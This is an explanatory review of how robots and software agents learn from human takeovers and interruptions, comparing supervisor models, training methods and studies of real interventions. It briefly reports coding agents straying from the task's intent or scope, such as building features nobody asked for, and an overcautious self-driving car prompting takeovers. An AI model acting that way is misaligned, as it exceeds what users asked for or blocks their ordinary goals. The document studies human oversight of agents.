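Suppose PACT marks steps 3 and 4 of the drifting robot's run as suspect, and at step 5 the critic rates the robot's proposal 0.90 and the human's steering 0.81. The correction of 0.09 lowers the target for step 4 from 0.81 to 0.72 and has almost no effect on step 3.

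But the correction depends only on the critic's ranking. If the critic rated the robot's proposal at 0.80, just below the human's steering, the correction would be zero and the target for the mistake would again be 0.72, even though the robot alone would average at most 0.15. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the correction gives a direction rather than a precise value. It also relies on the human's action being better, which it often was not in Teegavarapu and colleagues' logs.

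To check for overestimation, Liu and colleagues compared the critics' estimates in suspect segments with the returns of the rescued runs. On average, HIL-SERL's estimates were 0.02 to 0.11 above the returns in all five tasks, and PACT's were 0.04 to 0.15 below them. The returns include the human's success, so they overstate what the robot could have done alone. HIL-SERL therefore probably overestimates by more than these figures, and PACT's low estimates may be closer to the unaided value, though the comparison can't establish how close.

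The five tasks were pressing a toaster handle, inserting a block, picking up a toy banana, moving a toy eggplant to a plate, and moving a part from one peg to another. PACT raised average success from 58% to 82.5% and reduced the share of steps under human control from 47% to 32%. Average training time fell from 81 to 63 minutes. The largest gain was on the peg task, where success rose from 10% to 62.5%.

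PACT also trains the policy directly to move towards the human's action and away from the robot's, so these gains don't all come from the critic. Liu and colleagues tested PACT on the insertion task with each part removed in turn. After 30 minutes, full PACT succeeded in 90% of tests, compared with 80% without the policy's preference loss and 60% without the critic correction. These results support the claim that inflated values slow learning, but they cover only one task.

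The progress model is less reliable on tasks that include going backwards or repeating a movement. It learns from demonstrations in which progress rises evenly with time, so it may treat a necessary retreat as a mistake.

### ReF-HIL: a reference without the robot's mistakes

A method can also keep the robot's mistakes out of the data it uses to estimate the value of actions. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate reference on successful demonstrations and on the human's part of runs that the human took over and finished. The reference consists of a policy and estimates of how valuable its actions are. For the drifting robot, the reference would learn from steps 5 to 7 but not from steps 1 to 4, so the rescue could not raise the reference's estimate of the mistake's value.

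The reference also learns from runs that ended in a state the human marked as unrecoverable. The target value for such a state is set as if the robot will keep receiving a small penalty at each step and never succeed.

The robot's main critic still learns from all recorded steps. Its estimate has two parts:

Q(s, a) = B(s) + D(s, a)

B(s) is the value of the reference policy's action in that state, and D(s, a) is how much better or worse another action is. ReF-HIL then shapes each part with its own loss:

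- **Floor:** in states from successful human experience, B(s) incurs a loss if it falls below the separate reference's estimate.
- **Ranking:** for up to ten robot steps before a takeover, D(s, a) incurs a loss unless the robot's action ranks below the reference action by at least the cost of one step.

The floor preserves what the critic learned from the human's success, and the ranking loss keeps the robot's mistake from getting credit for that success. But the ranking loss treats every step it covers as worse than the reference. In the wall example, it would cover steps 1 to 4, even though the robot's action at step 1 was as good as any other.

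Luo, Wang and colleagues tested the method on five real-robot tasks, with 20 demonstrations for each:

| Task | ReF-HIL | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | 100% | 87% | 17% |
| Unscrewing a bottle cap | 100% | 77% | 2% |
| Fitting a gear | 95% | 38% | 7% |
| Picking up and inserting a plug | 92% | 5% | 0% |
| Routing two cables | 95% | 5% | 0% |

ReF-HIL reached 90% success within 18 to 63 minutes of training, depending on the task. HIL-SERL did poorly partly because the training time was short. Wang and Wang's version needed about five hours to learn the USB task.

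Removing both value losses lowered ReF-HIL's success rate on all five tasks, including a drop from 95% to 47% on cable routing. This test doesn't separate the effect of the ranking loss, which deals with the mistake, from the effect of the floor, which protects good actions.

The floor may account for much of the gain. Luo, Wang and colleagues compared the critics' estimates with the recorded returns of one successful cable-routing run that the robot completed alone. After about five minutes of training, the critic without the value losses was off by 0.65 on average, mainly because its estimates for the early steps were far too low. ReF-HIL's critic was off by 0.14. On a long task, a critic may undervalue good early actions because the success comes much later, and a method that only lowers the value of mistakes would not fix that.

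## When does a supervisor step in?

PACT and ReF-HIL treat certain steps as mistakes because a takeover followed them. Whether this is right depends on when the supervisor steps in. The log records the same flag for a person who waits until a crash is imminent as for one who grabs the controls at every wobble, so any interpretation of a takeover has to assume something about when people intervene.

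### Bayes' rule for takeovers

Suppose 10% of an agent's actions are bad, and the supervisor takes over for 70% of the bad ones and 2% of the fine ones. In 1,000 steps there are 100 bad actions, which draw 70 takeovers, and 900 fine ones, which draw 18. About 80% of the 88 takeovers are therefore responses to a bad action:

P(bad | takeover) = P(takeover | bad) × P(bad) / P(takeover) = 0.7 × 0.1 / 0.088 ≈ 0.80

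The other 912 steps include 30 bad actions, so after a non-intervention the chance that the action was bad is about 3%.

A nervous supervisor who also interrupts 20% of the fine actions would make 250 takeovers, and only 28% of them would be responses to a bad action. That share also changes when the agent does. If training reduces the share of bad actions to 1% and the original supervisor behaves as before, only 26% of takeovers would be responses to a bad action, because there are few left to catch. A method that gives every takeover the same label or penalty throughout training does not account for this change.

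What a takeover implies about the agent's action therefore depends on the chance of a takeover when the action is bad and the chance when it is fine. The models below define these probabilities in different ways. They also differ on whether "bad" describes the action the agent is about to take, the state it is in, or its recent run of actions.

### A fixed limit on cost

The simplest supervisor is the simulated driver that Spencer and colleagues used to test EIL. It has its own cost function Q_E and takes over when

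Q_E(s, agent's action) > B_E

The supervisor keeps control until the cost falls back below B_E. Unlike the arbitrary constant B in the learner's score, B_E is a real property of the supervisor. The model has no randomness, so the cost was certainly above B_E if the supervisor took over, and certainly not if it didn't.

For the drifting robot, let the cost be 1 minus the value of the robot's action, which gives 0.15 at step 3 and 0.40 at step 4. At step 5 the robot's proposed action is worth 0.20, so its cost is 0.80. If the human takes over at step 5 but not at step 4, the limit lies between 0.40 and 0.80. By this rule, the human found the action at step 4 acceptable, and EIL labels that action as bad only because of the window it adds before each takeover.

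A supervisor who takes over when cost exceeds a fixed limit doesn't compare the robot's action with the alternatives. On a floor so slippery that even the best steering gives a 30% chance of finishing, a supervisor with a limit of 0.50 would take over and then do no better than the robot. Such a takeover supports the acceptability bound, but it doesn't show that the human had a better action.

The rule also requires a supervisor who scores similar situations similarly. Spencer and colleagues tested an inconsistent expert in a car-racing game. It was a neural network that often gave very different scores to similar-looking scenes, so some bad states were treated as good and some good ones as bad. EIL and HG-DAgger both learned quickly at first but then stopped improving.

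### A gap between two actions

RLIF's value-based supervisor compares the agent's action with the human's. Luo and colleagues define the chance of a takeover in state *s* as

- β, if Q_ref(s, human's action) > Q_ref(s, agent's action) + δ
- 1 − β, otherwise

The supervisor judges actions using the value function Q_ref. If the human's action is better than the agent's by more than the *intervention threshold* δ, the supervisor considers the agent's action bad enough to replace. On the slippery floor the two actions have equal value, so this supervisor would usually leave the robot alone. A takeover is evidence that the supervisor judged the human's action better by more than δ, which is close to the assumption behind the implied preference.

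A takeover is weaker evidence against the agent's action than it looks. Luo and colleagues typically set β to about 0.95, so each acceptable action has a 5% chance of drawing a takeover. If 10% of the agent's actions exceed the gap, about 68% of takeovers are justified. If 5% do, half are justified, and below that most takeovers are needless. Over 100 acceptable steps, the supervisor would almost certainly interrupt at least once. Few people would supervise like that, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not fully represent human behaviour.

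RLIF's penalty also falls one step before the action this supervisor objects to. In the wall example with δ = 0.30, the robot's proposal at step 5 triggers the takeover because it is worth 0.20 and the human's steering is worth 0.55, a gap of 0.35. RLIF assigns the −1 to step 4, where the gap was 0.25 and the supervisor did not object.

This does no harm in the wall example because step 4 happened to be the robot's worst executed action. It could do harm if the robot drove correctly up to a junction and then proposed a wrong turn. The penalty would fall on the correct approach, and if the human stepped in soon enough, the wrong turn would never enter the training data. The agent might then learn to avoid the junction before it learned which way to turn.

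When the supervisor is itself a program, the designer can choose the rule. Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, compare two rules for an artificial teacher that supervises a student program. Under the action-likelihood rule, the teacher takes over when the student is unlikely to choose the teacher's actions:

average of log π_student(a | s) over the teacher's actions < ε

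Under the value-based rule, it takes over when it expects the student's choice to cost too much:

V_teacher(s) − average of Q_teacher(s, a) over the student's actions > ε

Suppose a cautious teacher wants to stay behind a slow car and the student wants to overtake. Under the first rule, the teacher takes over whenever the two differ, so the student never gets to overtake. Under the second rule, the teacher lets the student overtake if doing so has a high expected return. In the version that Xue and colleagues implemented, the teacher also steps in when its value estimates for the student's action differ too much from one another. Such a takeover shows that the teacher is unsure, and the student's action may be good.

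### Effort and expectations

MILE drops the sharp threshold and makes a takeover gradually more likely as the gap grows. It also takes into account that people usually can't see the robot's next action. Korkmaz and Bıyık give the chance of a takeover, for a particular action the human has in mind, as

Φ(Q(s, human's action) − expected Q(s, robot's action) − c)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which makes this a *probit model*. The constant *c* represents the effort of intervening. The expectation is over the human's *mental model*, or what the human believes the robot may do next. The overall chance of intervening in a state is an average over the actions the human might take, where an action with value Q has a probability proportional to exp(Q). This treats the human as a noisy expert who usually favours better actions.

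USC RASC, the robotics centre at the University of Southern California, illustrates the model with a robot arm moving quickly towards a glass of water. Most people would step in because they expect the arm to knock the glass over. They would be less likely to step in if the glass were empty, since the same movement would do less harm.

The formula has no separate noise scale, which amounts to a standard deviation of 1. That is far too much noise for values between 0 and 1, so the wall example needs an added scale σ:

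Φ((value gap − c) / σ)

The table compares the models with δ and *c* both at 0.30, assuming that the human predicts the robot's action correctly and has the action from the example in mind.

| Step | Value gap | RLIF's rule, β = 0.95 | Probit, σ = 1 | Probit, σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 38% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.02 | 5% | 39% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 0.08 | 5% | 41% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 5% | 48% | 31% |
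| 5 | 0.35 | 95% | 52% | 69% |

With σ = 1, the supervisor is almost as likely to take over from a perfect action as from a terrible one. With σ = 0.1, the exact step of a single takeover still depends partly on chance. If the noise is independent at each step and the robot repeats the same drift, the supervisor would take over at step 5 in 47% of runs, at step 4 in 30%, and after step 5 or never in 21%.

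Takeovers and non-interventions also differ in strength as evidence. Suppose a learner considers it equally likely that an action had a gap of 0.08 or 0.25. A takeover raises the probability of the larger gap from 50% to 96%, but a non-intervention lowers it only to 41%, so a single step without a takeover near the threshold is weak evidence that the gap was small.

Korkmaz and Bıyık adjusted the standard deviation in their experiments because the size of the numbers in the formula varies between tasks. On their real robot they used *c* = 70 and σ = 100, which makes the chance of a takeover 24% even when the gap is zero. A takeover can therefore multiply the odds of a large gap, relative to no gap, by about four at most, whereas in the opening example it multiplied the odds of a bad action by 35.

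The human's mental model of the robot matters as much as the gap. Suppose that at step 4 the human thinks the robot is equally likely to keep drifting (0.60) or to straighten out with the best steering (0.85). The expected value is 0.725, so the perceived gap shrinks to 0.125 and the chance of a takeover falls from 31% to 4%. The human lets a harmful action pass without approving of it. At step 1, if the human expects a swerve worth only 0.40, the perceived gap is 0.55 and a takeover is almost certain, even though the robot was about to drive well.

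Under MILE, a takeover is evidence about the human's prediction, and about the robot only to the extent that the prediction is accurate. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that it is accurate and list this assumption as a limitation. A display of the planned path, like the one in Jiang and colleagues' headset, would make the assumption more likely to hold.

### How MILE trains the policy and the mental model

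The robot knows neither the action values nor the human's expectations. MILE gets round the first problem with its assumption about how the human chooses actions. If the human's policy π_h gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q), then for any two actions

ln π_h(a | s) − ln π_h(a′ | s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

The formula for takeovers can therefore use differences in log-probability in place of differences in value, and the learner needs no reward or critic. MILE fits one neural network to each of the two remaining unknowns, the human's policy and the human's mental model of the robot. The network for the human's policy is also the robot's policy, so the robot learns to act as the human would.

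For continuous actions, such as arm movements, training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

J = λJ₁ + (1 − λ)J₂

- **Intervention loss, J₁:** the average of −log(probability that the model gave to what the supervisor did), over all steps. What the supervisor did is either a takeover or a non-intervention.
- **Policy loss, J₂:** the average of −log π(human's action | s), over the steps under human control.

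Korkmaz and Bıyık set λ to 0.5. J₂ is an ordinary imitation loss that changes only the policy, while J₁ changes both the policy and the mental model, because the predicted chance of a takeover depends on both. J₁ pushes the policy away from the action the mental model predicted for the robot if the human takes over, and towards it otherwise. When the robot chooses from a short list of actions, a single loss replaces J₁ and J₂ by treating "no intervention" as one more option.

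In the wall example with σ = 0.1, J₁ is only 0.01 at step 3 but about 0.37 at steps 4 and 5. Under the model, the human had a 69% chance of not intervening at step 4 and a 69% chance of taking over at step 5. The learner therefore learns little from non-intervention while the robot is driving well, and much more from steps where the human could plausibly have intervened or not.

The push at step 4 is in the wrong direction, because the human didn't take over and that makes the robot's most harmful action look better than it was. This error corrects itself over many runs, because the human takes over in 31% of such cases. Each takeover pushes the other way, and the opposing pushes balance at the true gap of 0.25. EIL has no such balance, because its hinge losses don't allow for a supervisor who sometimes lets a bad action pass.

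The balance holds only if *c* and σ are right, and MILE doesn't learn them. How often a person takes over depends on the gap minus the effort of taking over, *c*, so a large gap with a high *c* can produce the same takeover rate as a small gap with a low one. If the human's real *c* were 0.40 and the model assumed 0.30, the learner would underestimate every gap by 0.10.

The mental model creates a similar ambiguity. After a surprising takeover, training can reduce J₁ by changing the policy, or by changing the mental model so that the human is predicted to have expected something worse from the robot. In the version for continuous actions, neither loss contains the robot's recorded action, so the mental model's starting point is its main link to what the robot did. On the real robot, Korkmaz and Bıyık initialized it from the three runs that participants had watched beforehand, which is sensible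 because people's expectations came from those runs. The mental model is useful only during training, and the robot runs on the policy alone. In simulation, MILE matched or beat the five methods it was compared with.

### Guarding a perceived safe set

A supervisor may also judge only the situation and ignore the agent's next action. In *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018) describe a person who watches for the moment when a robot is about to pass the point of no return.

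Their model uses *reachability analysis*. It starts with the states the robot must never enter, such as those inside an obstacle. For every other state *x*, it computes how close the robot would come to the obstacle if it steered as well as possible from there under the worst outside disturbances. The result, V(x), is positive if the robot can still stay clear, and the states where it is positive make up the *safe set*. A car that moves at a constant speed and can turn only so fast leaves the safe set some distance before it hits anything.

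The human doesn't know V. They have their own idea of how the robot moves, which leads to a different function, V_S, and they keep a safety margin μ. The supervisor steps in when

V_S(x) + w ≤ μ

where *w* is random noise with a mean of zero, drawn afresh for each judgement. Someone who thinks the robot turns more slowly than it does will step in too early, and so will someone with a wide margin. A takeover therefore implies that the state looked nearly unsafe to this person. The robot may have been in no danger and may even have been about to turn away.

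For the drifting robot, the value of the state can serve as V_S. A supervisor with a limit of 0.70 would take over at step 5, where the value is 0.60, regardless of what the robot was about to do next. The action at step 4 is to blame because it brought the robot into that state. RLIF therefore penalizes the right action here, although it penalizes the wrong one under its own model of the supervisor. The takeover would not support the preference pair from step 5, because the supervisor never compared two actions.

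McPherson and colleagues estimate V_S and μ from the points where a person intervenes. They compute a library of value functions for robots with different maximum turning speeds. For each function, the best estimate of μ is the average value at those points, and the spread of the values gives the noise. They then pick the function that makes the observed points most likely.

In the experiment, twelve people each drove a simulated vehicle for a minute, then watched vehicles head towards an obstacle and chose when to intervene. Of the 440 interventions in the analysis, 397 (90%) came while the vehicle could still have avoided the obstacle. It would therefore have been wrong to treat most of these interventions as signs that a crash had become unavoidable.

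The participants then supervised teams of vehicles that detected and avoided an obstacle 80% of the time. They could save a vehicle by removing an obstacle it had failed to detect, but each removal lost them points, so they had to infer from the vehicle's movement whether it had detected the obstacle. Needless removals averaged 12.5 per trial when the vehicles turned away at the last safe moment, and 7.3 when they turned at the boundary estimated for that person. The model had predicted that removals would fall to 55% of the higher figure, and they fell to 58%.

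A third group of vehicles treated every obstacle as twice its size. This reduced needless removals to 4.7, though the difference from the vehicles that used each person's boundary was not statistically significant. The experiment is good evidence that people step in across a larger region than the truly dangerous one, but weaker evidence that modelling each person's boundary is worth the effort.

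It also shows that changing the agent can make takeovers more informative. If a robot always turns away from obstacles it detects before it reaches the supervisor's boundary, an ideal supervisor who sees it cross that boundary can conclude that it hasn't detected the obstacle, so an intervention points to a real failure. With noisy supervisors, the robot has to turn a little earlier. According to McPherson and colleagues, adding two standard deviations of the noise to the margin should avoid over 97% of the states where people had intervened.

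### Too little progress

None of these supervisors reliably steps in when a robot stands still, not even one that judges it by the value gap. With a discount of 0.99 and a goal 50 steps away, waiting for one step lowers the value from 0.605 to 0.599, a gap of 0.006. The gap stays that small however long the robot waits, because each action value assumes that the robot will start moving on the next step. A supervisor with a threshold of 0.30 would therefore never step in.

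Teegavarapu and colleagues instead have their simulated supervisor look back over the last *k* steps. The chance of a takeover at step *t* is

- p_slow, if V(s_t) − V(s_(t−k)) < m
- p_other, otherwise

V is the value of a state under a well-trained reference policy, and *m* is the least progress the supervisor tolerates. This threshold fits the finding that people step in after a stall. It also fits the accounts of robot operators in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), some of whom gave the robot time to recover before stepping in.

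Teegavarapu and colleagues tried values of *k* from 1 to 32 and of *m* from −0.5 to 0.5, and kept the pair with the best F1 score. A model's F1 score is high when it catches most real takeovers and raises few false alarms. Because takeovers are rare, choosing by accuracy would have favoured a model that never predicts one. The same *k* and *m* apply to every person and task, and the two probabilities come from the rates in the human data.

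In the wall example the values are undiscounted, so even perfect driving makes no progress by this measure and *m* must be negative. With *k* = 2 and *m* = −0.20, the change over the last two steps is −0.02 at step 3, −0.10 at step 4 and −0.33 at step 5, where the supervisor becomes likely to take over. The takeover is evidence against the actions at steps 3 and 4 together. It doesn't show that step 4 did three times as much damage as step 3, and it isn't evidence about the robot's proposal at step 5. The example supports methods that spread blame over several earlier steps, such as EIL, which uses a window, and Res-HIL, which uses graded penalties.

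On long tasks, a single value of *m* can be too strict when the robot is far from the goal. With a discount of 0.99, a robot that drives perfectly for ten steps raises its value by 0.064 if it starts 50 steps from the goal, but by only 0.014 if it starts 200 steps away. A supervisor who expects a gain of at least 0.03 would consider the robot stalled in the second case. Measuring progress by the reduction in steps left to the goal would avoid this.

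### Takeovers for other reasons

People also take over for reasons that have little to do with how good the agent's action was. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues recorded 20 people who each completed 20 tasks on websites with a software agent (*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, 2026). Participants often stepped in because the agent had clicked the wrong thing or was stuck in a loop, but they also took over to get past a captcha, or to prevent a mistake the agent had made in an earlier attempt and might not repeat.

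Some takeovers came from instructions that left something out. A person who asked for toothpaste might not realise they wanted a particular brand until they saw the agent choosing another. The agent's choice was reasonable given what it knew, and the takeover supplied a new instruction. Such cases raise the chance of a takeover when the action is fine, so by Bayes' rule each takeover is weaker evidence of a mistake.

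Guo and colleagues therefore fine-tune a model instead of specifying a threshold. The model reads the current screenshot and page structure, the agent's proposed action and everything done so far, and predicts whether the user will intervene at this step. It can learn triggers that no formula lists, including habits of particular kinds of user, but its predictions don't translate into differences in value. A 69% chance of a takeover implies a value gap of 0.35 in a probit model with known settings, whereas the same 69% from the fine-tuned model could reflect a serious mistake or a captcha.

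## Do real supervisors behave as the threshold models say?

The models make different predictions about the moment of a takeover. If people react to a bad action, the agent's action at that moment should be unusually poor. If they react to slow progress, the action may look ordinary, but the steps before it should have achieved little. We can test these predictions on records of real takeovers if we have some way to tell how good each action was.

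### Eight people and a simulated arm

Teegavarapu and colleagues ran their study in simulation so they could calculate this. Eight people each supervised a robot arm on three tasks, which produced 24 runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. The humans were in control for about 40,000 of those steps. The arm was learning throughout, using the HIL-SERL method. Participants watched it from two camera angles and took over with a 3D mouse.

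For each task, the researchers trained a reference policy and used its value estimates to calculate two numbers at each step:

- **Action quality:** Q(s, robot's action) / Q(s, best action)
- **Recent progress:** the change in V over the last *k* steps

Action quality was nearly the same at takeovers as at other steps. For every participant and every task, recent progress was lower before takeovers.

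The researchers then tested how well each number predicted when people would intervene. In the table, precision is the share of predicted interventions that happened, and recall is the share of actual interventions that the rule predicted.

| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Intervene when the action is poor | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Intervene when recent progress is slow | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Intervene at random, as often as people did | 8.4% | 8.4% |

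These figures also show how much an intervention reveals about the robot. People intervened at about 8.4% of steps, so the progress rule must have flagged 0.606 × 0.084 / 0.175, or 29%, of all steps. An intervention therefore raises the probability that recent progress was slow from 29% to 61%. By the same calculation, it raises the probability of a poor action only from 33% to 45%.

Progress is the better explanation, but it leaves a lot unexplained. About 39% of interventions came when progress was fast enough by the rule's standard, and supervisors did not intervene at more than four-fifths of the steps the rule flagged. The comparison may also favour the progress rule slightly, because Teegavarapu and colleagues describe both its tuning data and its test data as held-out but don't say that the two were separate.

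In a second test, four people supervised six learning methods on two of the tasks, in 48 runs total. A simulated supervisor that used the progress rule ranked the six methods in the same order as the real supervisors did. Simulated supervisors that intervened at random or reacted to poor actions produced different rankings.

### Why the last action looks ordinary

Suppose an arm is 50 steps from its goal and wavers for 20 steps without getting closer. As with a robot that stands still, each wasted step loses very little value by itself. But an arm that had moved well would now be 30 steps from the goal, and with a discount factor of 0.99, its state would be worth 0.74 instead of 0.61.

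If the human takes over at this point, blaming only the last action would be a mistake. RLIF's penalty suits a stall quite well because it spreads backwards, so the first of the 20 steps still gets a return of about −0.83. EIL with a 15-step window would label the last 15 steps bad and the first five acceptable, though those were just as wasteful. A preference pair from the takeover contains no direct information about the stall.

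The study doesn't rule out that single actions sometimes matter. Dropping an object can set the task back many steps at once, and an average over thousands of ordinary movements could easily hide a few such cases.

There are other reasons for caution. All eight participants were familiar with operating robots remotely. The study's protocol gave insufficient progress as a reason to intervene, so the participants may partly have been following instructions. The study also took place in simulation, where nothing can get hurt or broken, which removes one of the main reasons to react to a single dangerous movement.

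The measure of progress also has a weakness. It comes from one reference policy per task, so an arm moving into position for a good grasp might appear to make no progress if the reference policy would grasp the object from the other side.

### What people expect of the robot

Threshold models usually assume that the supervisor's standard doesn't depend on how good the robot is. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, tested this with 60 people and a real robot arm. The arm tried to place coloured shapes in matching holes, and each person watched 64 attempts. Participants could grab and guide the arm whenever they thought it necessary.

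Participants believed that the robot was learning from them, but it was following a script. Without help, it would have succeeded in 25% of attempts for half of the participants and in 75% for the rest. In half of the planned failures, the arm headed for a hole of the wrong colour, and in the other half it missed the holes.

The researchers also varied the arm's *legibility*, or how easily an observer can tell where it is going. "Predictable" motion took a short, efficient path, "legible" motion exaggerated the direction of the goal, and "illegible" motion first headed towards other holes. The two levels of competence and three kinds of motion made six groups of ten people.

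Wang and colleagues expected people to trust the competent robot and therefore correct it later. They found the opposite for predictable and legible motion:

| | Weak robot | Competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Time of first correction, predictable motion | 14.3 s | 13.5 s |
| Time of first correction, legible motion | 14.8 s | 13.6 s |
| Share of path remaining, predictable motion | 5% | 14% |
| Share of path remaining, legible motion | 4% | 16% |
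| Successful attempts that people corrected needlessly | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Failing attempts that people did not correct, as published | 11.3% | 2.8% |

The last row is doubtful because it doesn't fit the paper's other figures. The 30 people with the weak robot watched 1,920 attempts, of which 1,440 were going to fail. If they had missed 11.3% of the failures, they would have made about 1,290 corrections in total, including the needless ones, but the paper lists 1,411. A miss rate of 2.8% would give 1,409.

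Another figure suggests that the two rates of missed failures are in the wrong columns. In the group with the 11.3% rate, failures reportedly made up 4.1% of uncorrected attempts. That is about right for a robot that usually succeeds, but for the weak robot the share should be about 26%. If the rates are swapped, people overlooked more failures by the competent robot, as Wang and colleagues originally predicted.

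The figures for needless corrections fit the other figures much better, and they affect what can be inferred from a correction. Whichever missed rate belongs to which robot, about three-quarters of corrections to the competent robot came in attempts that were going to fail, compared with 99% for the weak robot. The competent robot had fewer failures to correct, but that explains only part of the difference. If people had corrected only 2.0% of its successful attempts, about 94% of the corrections would have come in attempts that were going to fail.

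Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect a lot from a competent robot and step in at the first sign that it may fall short, but give a weak robot the benefit of the doubt. In a threshold model, this means the intervention threshold falls as the robot's reputation improves. MILE's account of expectations predicts instead that people should have corrected the weak robot earlier.

Something other than high expectations could also explain this result. People with the weak robot had to correct about three-quarters of its attempts, and they may have learned that it was less work to wait until the arm was near the holes. The needless corrections also varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, so a few participants may account for many of them. Because each person saw only one level of competence, the study doesn't show that a person's standard rises as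 a robot improves.

The legibility of the robot's motion did not significantly affect how accurately people judged whether it needed help. This is a little surprising, since legible motion should make a wrong destination easier to spot.

### Corrections that come late

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, studied what prompts corrections, using a larger dataset from the same task, with 3,585 corrections by 120 people. They trained a neural network on seven features of the arm's motion to predict whether and when a person would step in. The features included how directly the arm was moving towards the correct hole, how steady its motion was, and how efficient its path was.

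The full model predicted corrections better than one that used only the efficiency of the path, as many earlier models of intervention do. Removing any single feature made no drastic difference, so people probably respond to several aspects of the motion. Removing the distance to the goal even improved the predictions for most ranges of correction times.

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald conclude that the decision depends on the robot's earlier motion as well as its current state. This agrees with the finding about stalled progress, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of history, because both models had access to the whole sequence. Wang and Fitzgerald's test, in which shuffling the histories made forecasts worse, is more direct evidence.

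Many participants waited until the end of the motion to intervene. Wang and Fitzgerald found only 876 suitable corrections in the first 90% of the planned motion, which suggests that most came in the last tenth. A supervisor's failure to intervene is therefore a poor sign of approval. An arm carrying a red square to the blue hole may be on the wrong course for several seconds before anyone stops it, and EIL would label most of that motion good enough.

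### Drivers who switch off the automation

Laboratory participants have little to think about besides the task they supervise, but drivers have other reasons to take over. For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), Nordhoff and De Winter interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and an early version of Full Self-Driving.

Many drivers described mistakes by the car, such as swerving towards other traffic, choosing the wrong lane or running a red light. Others took over because they expected a mistake. One driver took over rather than find out whether the car would accelerate fast enough through a gap in oncoming traffic. Nordhoff and De Winter point out that some of these takeovers may have been unnecessary, since nobody knows what the car would have done.

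Drivers sometimes took over for reasons that had little or nothing to do with the car's safety, such as being in a hurry, having an uncomfortable passenger, or enjoying driving. One driver considered switching the system off near a woman with a dog because a clumsy turn would have been embarrassing, though the driver wasn't afraid of hitting them. The car had not made the turn yet, so the driver was not responding to a bad action.

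The interviews show that these causes exist, but not how common they are. The drivers came from online Tesla communities and described their habits from memory. Some of their answers were about leaving the automation off for a whole trip, which isn't a takeover.

Waymo, a self-driving car company, used simulations to estimate what would have happened if its test drivers had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes the results for 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix in 2019. For each disengagement, a simulation started with the car's real position and speed and ran the same version of the driving software for a few more seconds.

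The first simulation assumed that other road users would move exactly as they had in reality. If the car's simulated path overlapped with someone else's, the researchers predicted whether the two would really have touched, using a model of how people brake and swerve.

More than 99.9% of disengagements involved no contact. The simulations produced 29 contacts, so there must have been more than 29,000 disengagements. According to Schwall and colleagues, only a tiny fraction of disengagements happened for safety reasons.

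A learner that treated each of these takeovers as a narrowly avoided crash would therefore nearly always be wrong. Even a simulated crash would not prove that the car had driven badly, because in nearly all the real and simulated contacts another road user made an error or broke a traffic rule.

The absence of contact doesn't show that the car drove well, either. The simulations covered only a few seconds, and the contact figure leaves out near misses, discomfort and getting stuck. Schwall and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which the car slows for a pedestrian and the operator, who can see that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over to keep up speed. The car was safe but too cautious, and a test for crashes wouldn't detect the reason for the takeover.

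### Interrupting a coding agent

Software agents provide much larger records. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code. Users can interrupt it while it works. An interruption resembles an emergency stop, although the user may then type an explanation.

Anthropic used its Claude model to sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. The most common reasons were:

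| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
| The user changed the requirements | 5% |

The last three reasons, 19% of the total, don't imply that the agent had done anything wrong. The 17% category resembles the stalls in the robot study, though it also includes agents that did more than the user wanted. The largest category is hard to interpret because it combines cases where the agent made a mistake with cases where the user had left out information. Anthropic couldn't check the classifications by hand because of its privacy rules.

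Experience also changes what an interruption means. People who had used Claude Code for about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with about 9% for experienced users. Anthropic explains that new users tend to approve each action in advance, so they have less need to interrupt, while experienced users more often let the agent run and step in when something needs to change. The higher rate is therefore not good evidence that the agent behaved worse for experienced users.

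Mistakes still seem to affect how often supervisors intervene. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is what one would expect if many interventions were responses to failures, though other things may also have changed over those months.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that developers reported intervening mainly when an agent strayed from the intent, scope or direction of the task, and less often because of individual errors. For example, an agent may write good code for a feature nobody asked for. The mistake is the decision to build the feature, which the agent may have made many steps before the interruption.

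A lack of interruptions is weak evidence that users are satisfied. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns but objected to its response after about 46% of prompts. They did one or the other after 50.2% of prompts, so users probably objected to nearly half of the work they didn't interrupt. Anthropic found that a typical turn lasts about 45 seconds, so waiting for the agent to finish may often be easier than stopping it.

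Some people also take over because they would rather finish the job themselves. In the web-browsing study by Guo and colleagues, one group of users stepped in rarely and late, then tended to keep control until the end. Their takeovers often coincided with completing the task, so the agent's previous click may have been fine.

### Five causes of takeovers

The evidence suggests five broad causes of takeovers, which have different implications for the steps beforehand. The table applies each cause to the robot that drifted towards the wall, whose log would look the same in every case.

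| Cause | What it implies about the earlier steps | The drifting robot |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent harm | The agent is in a dangerous state, and its recent actions are suspect unless something else created the danger. | Step 4 is most to blame, because it reduced the chance of finishing undamaged from 0.85 to 0.60. |
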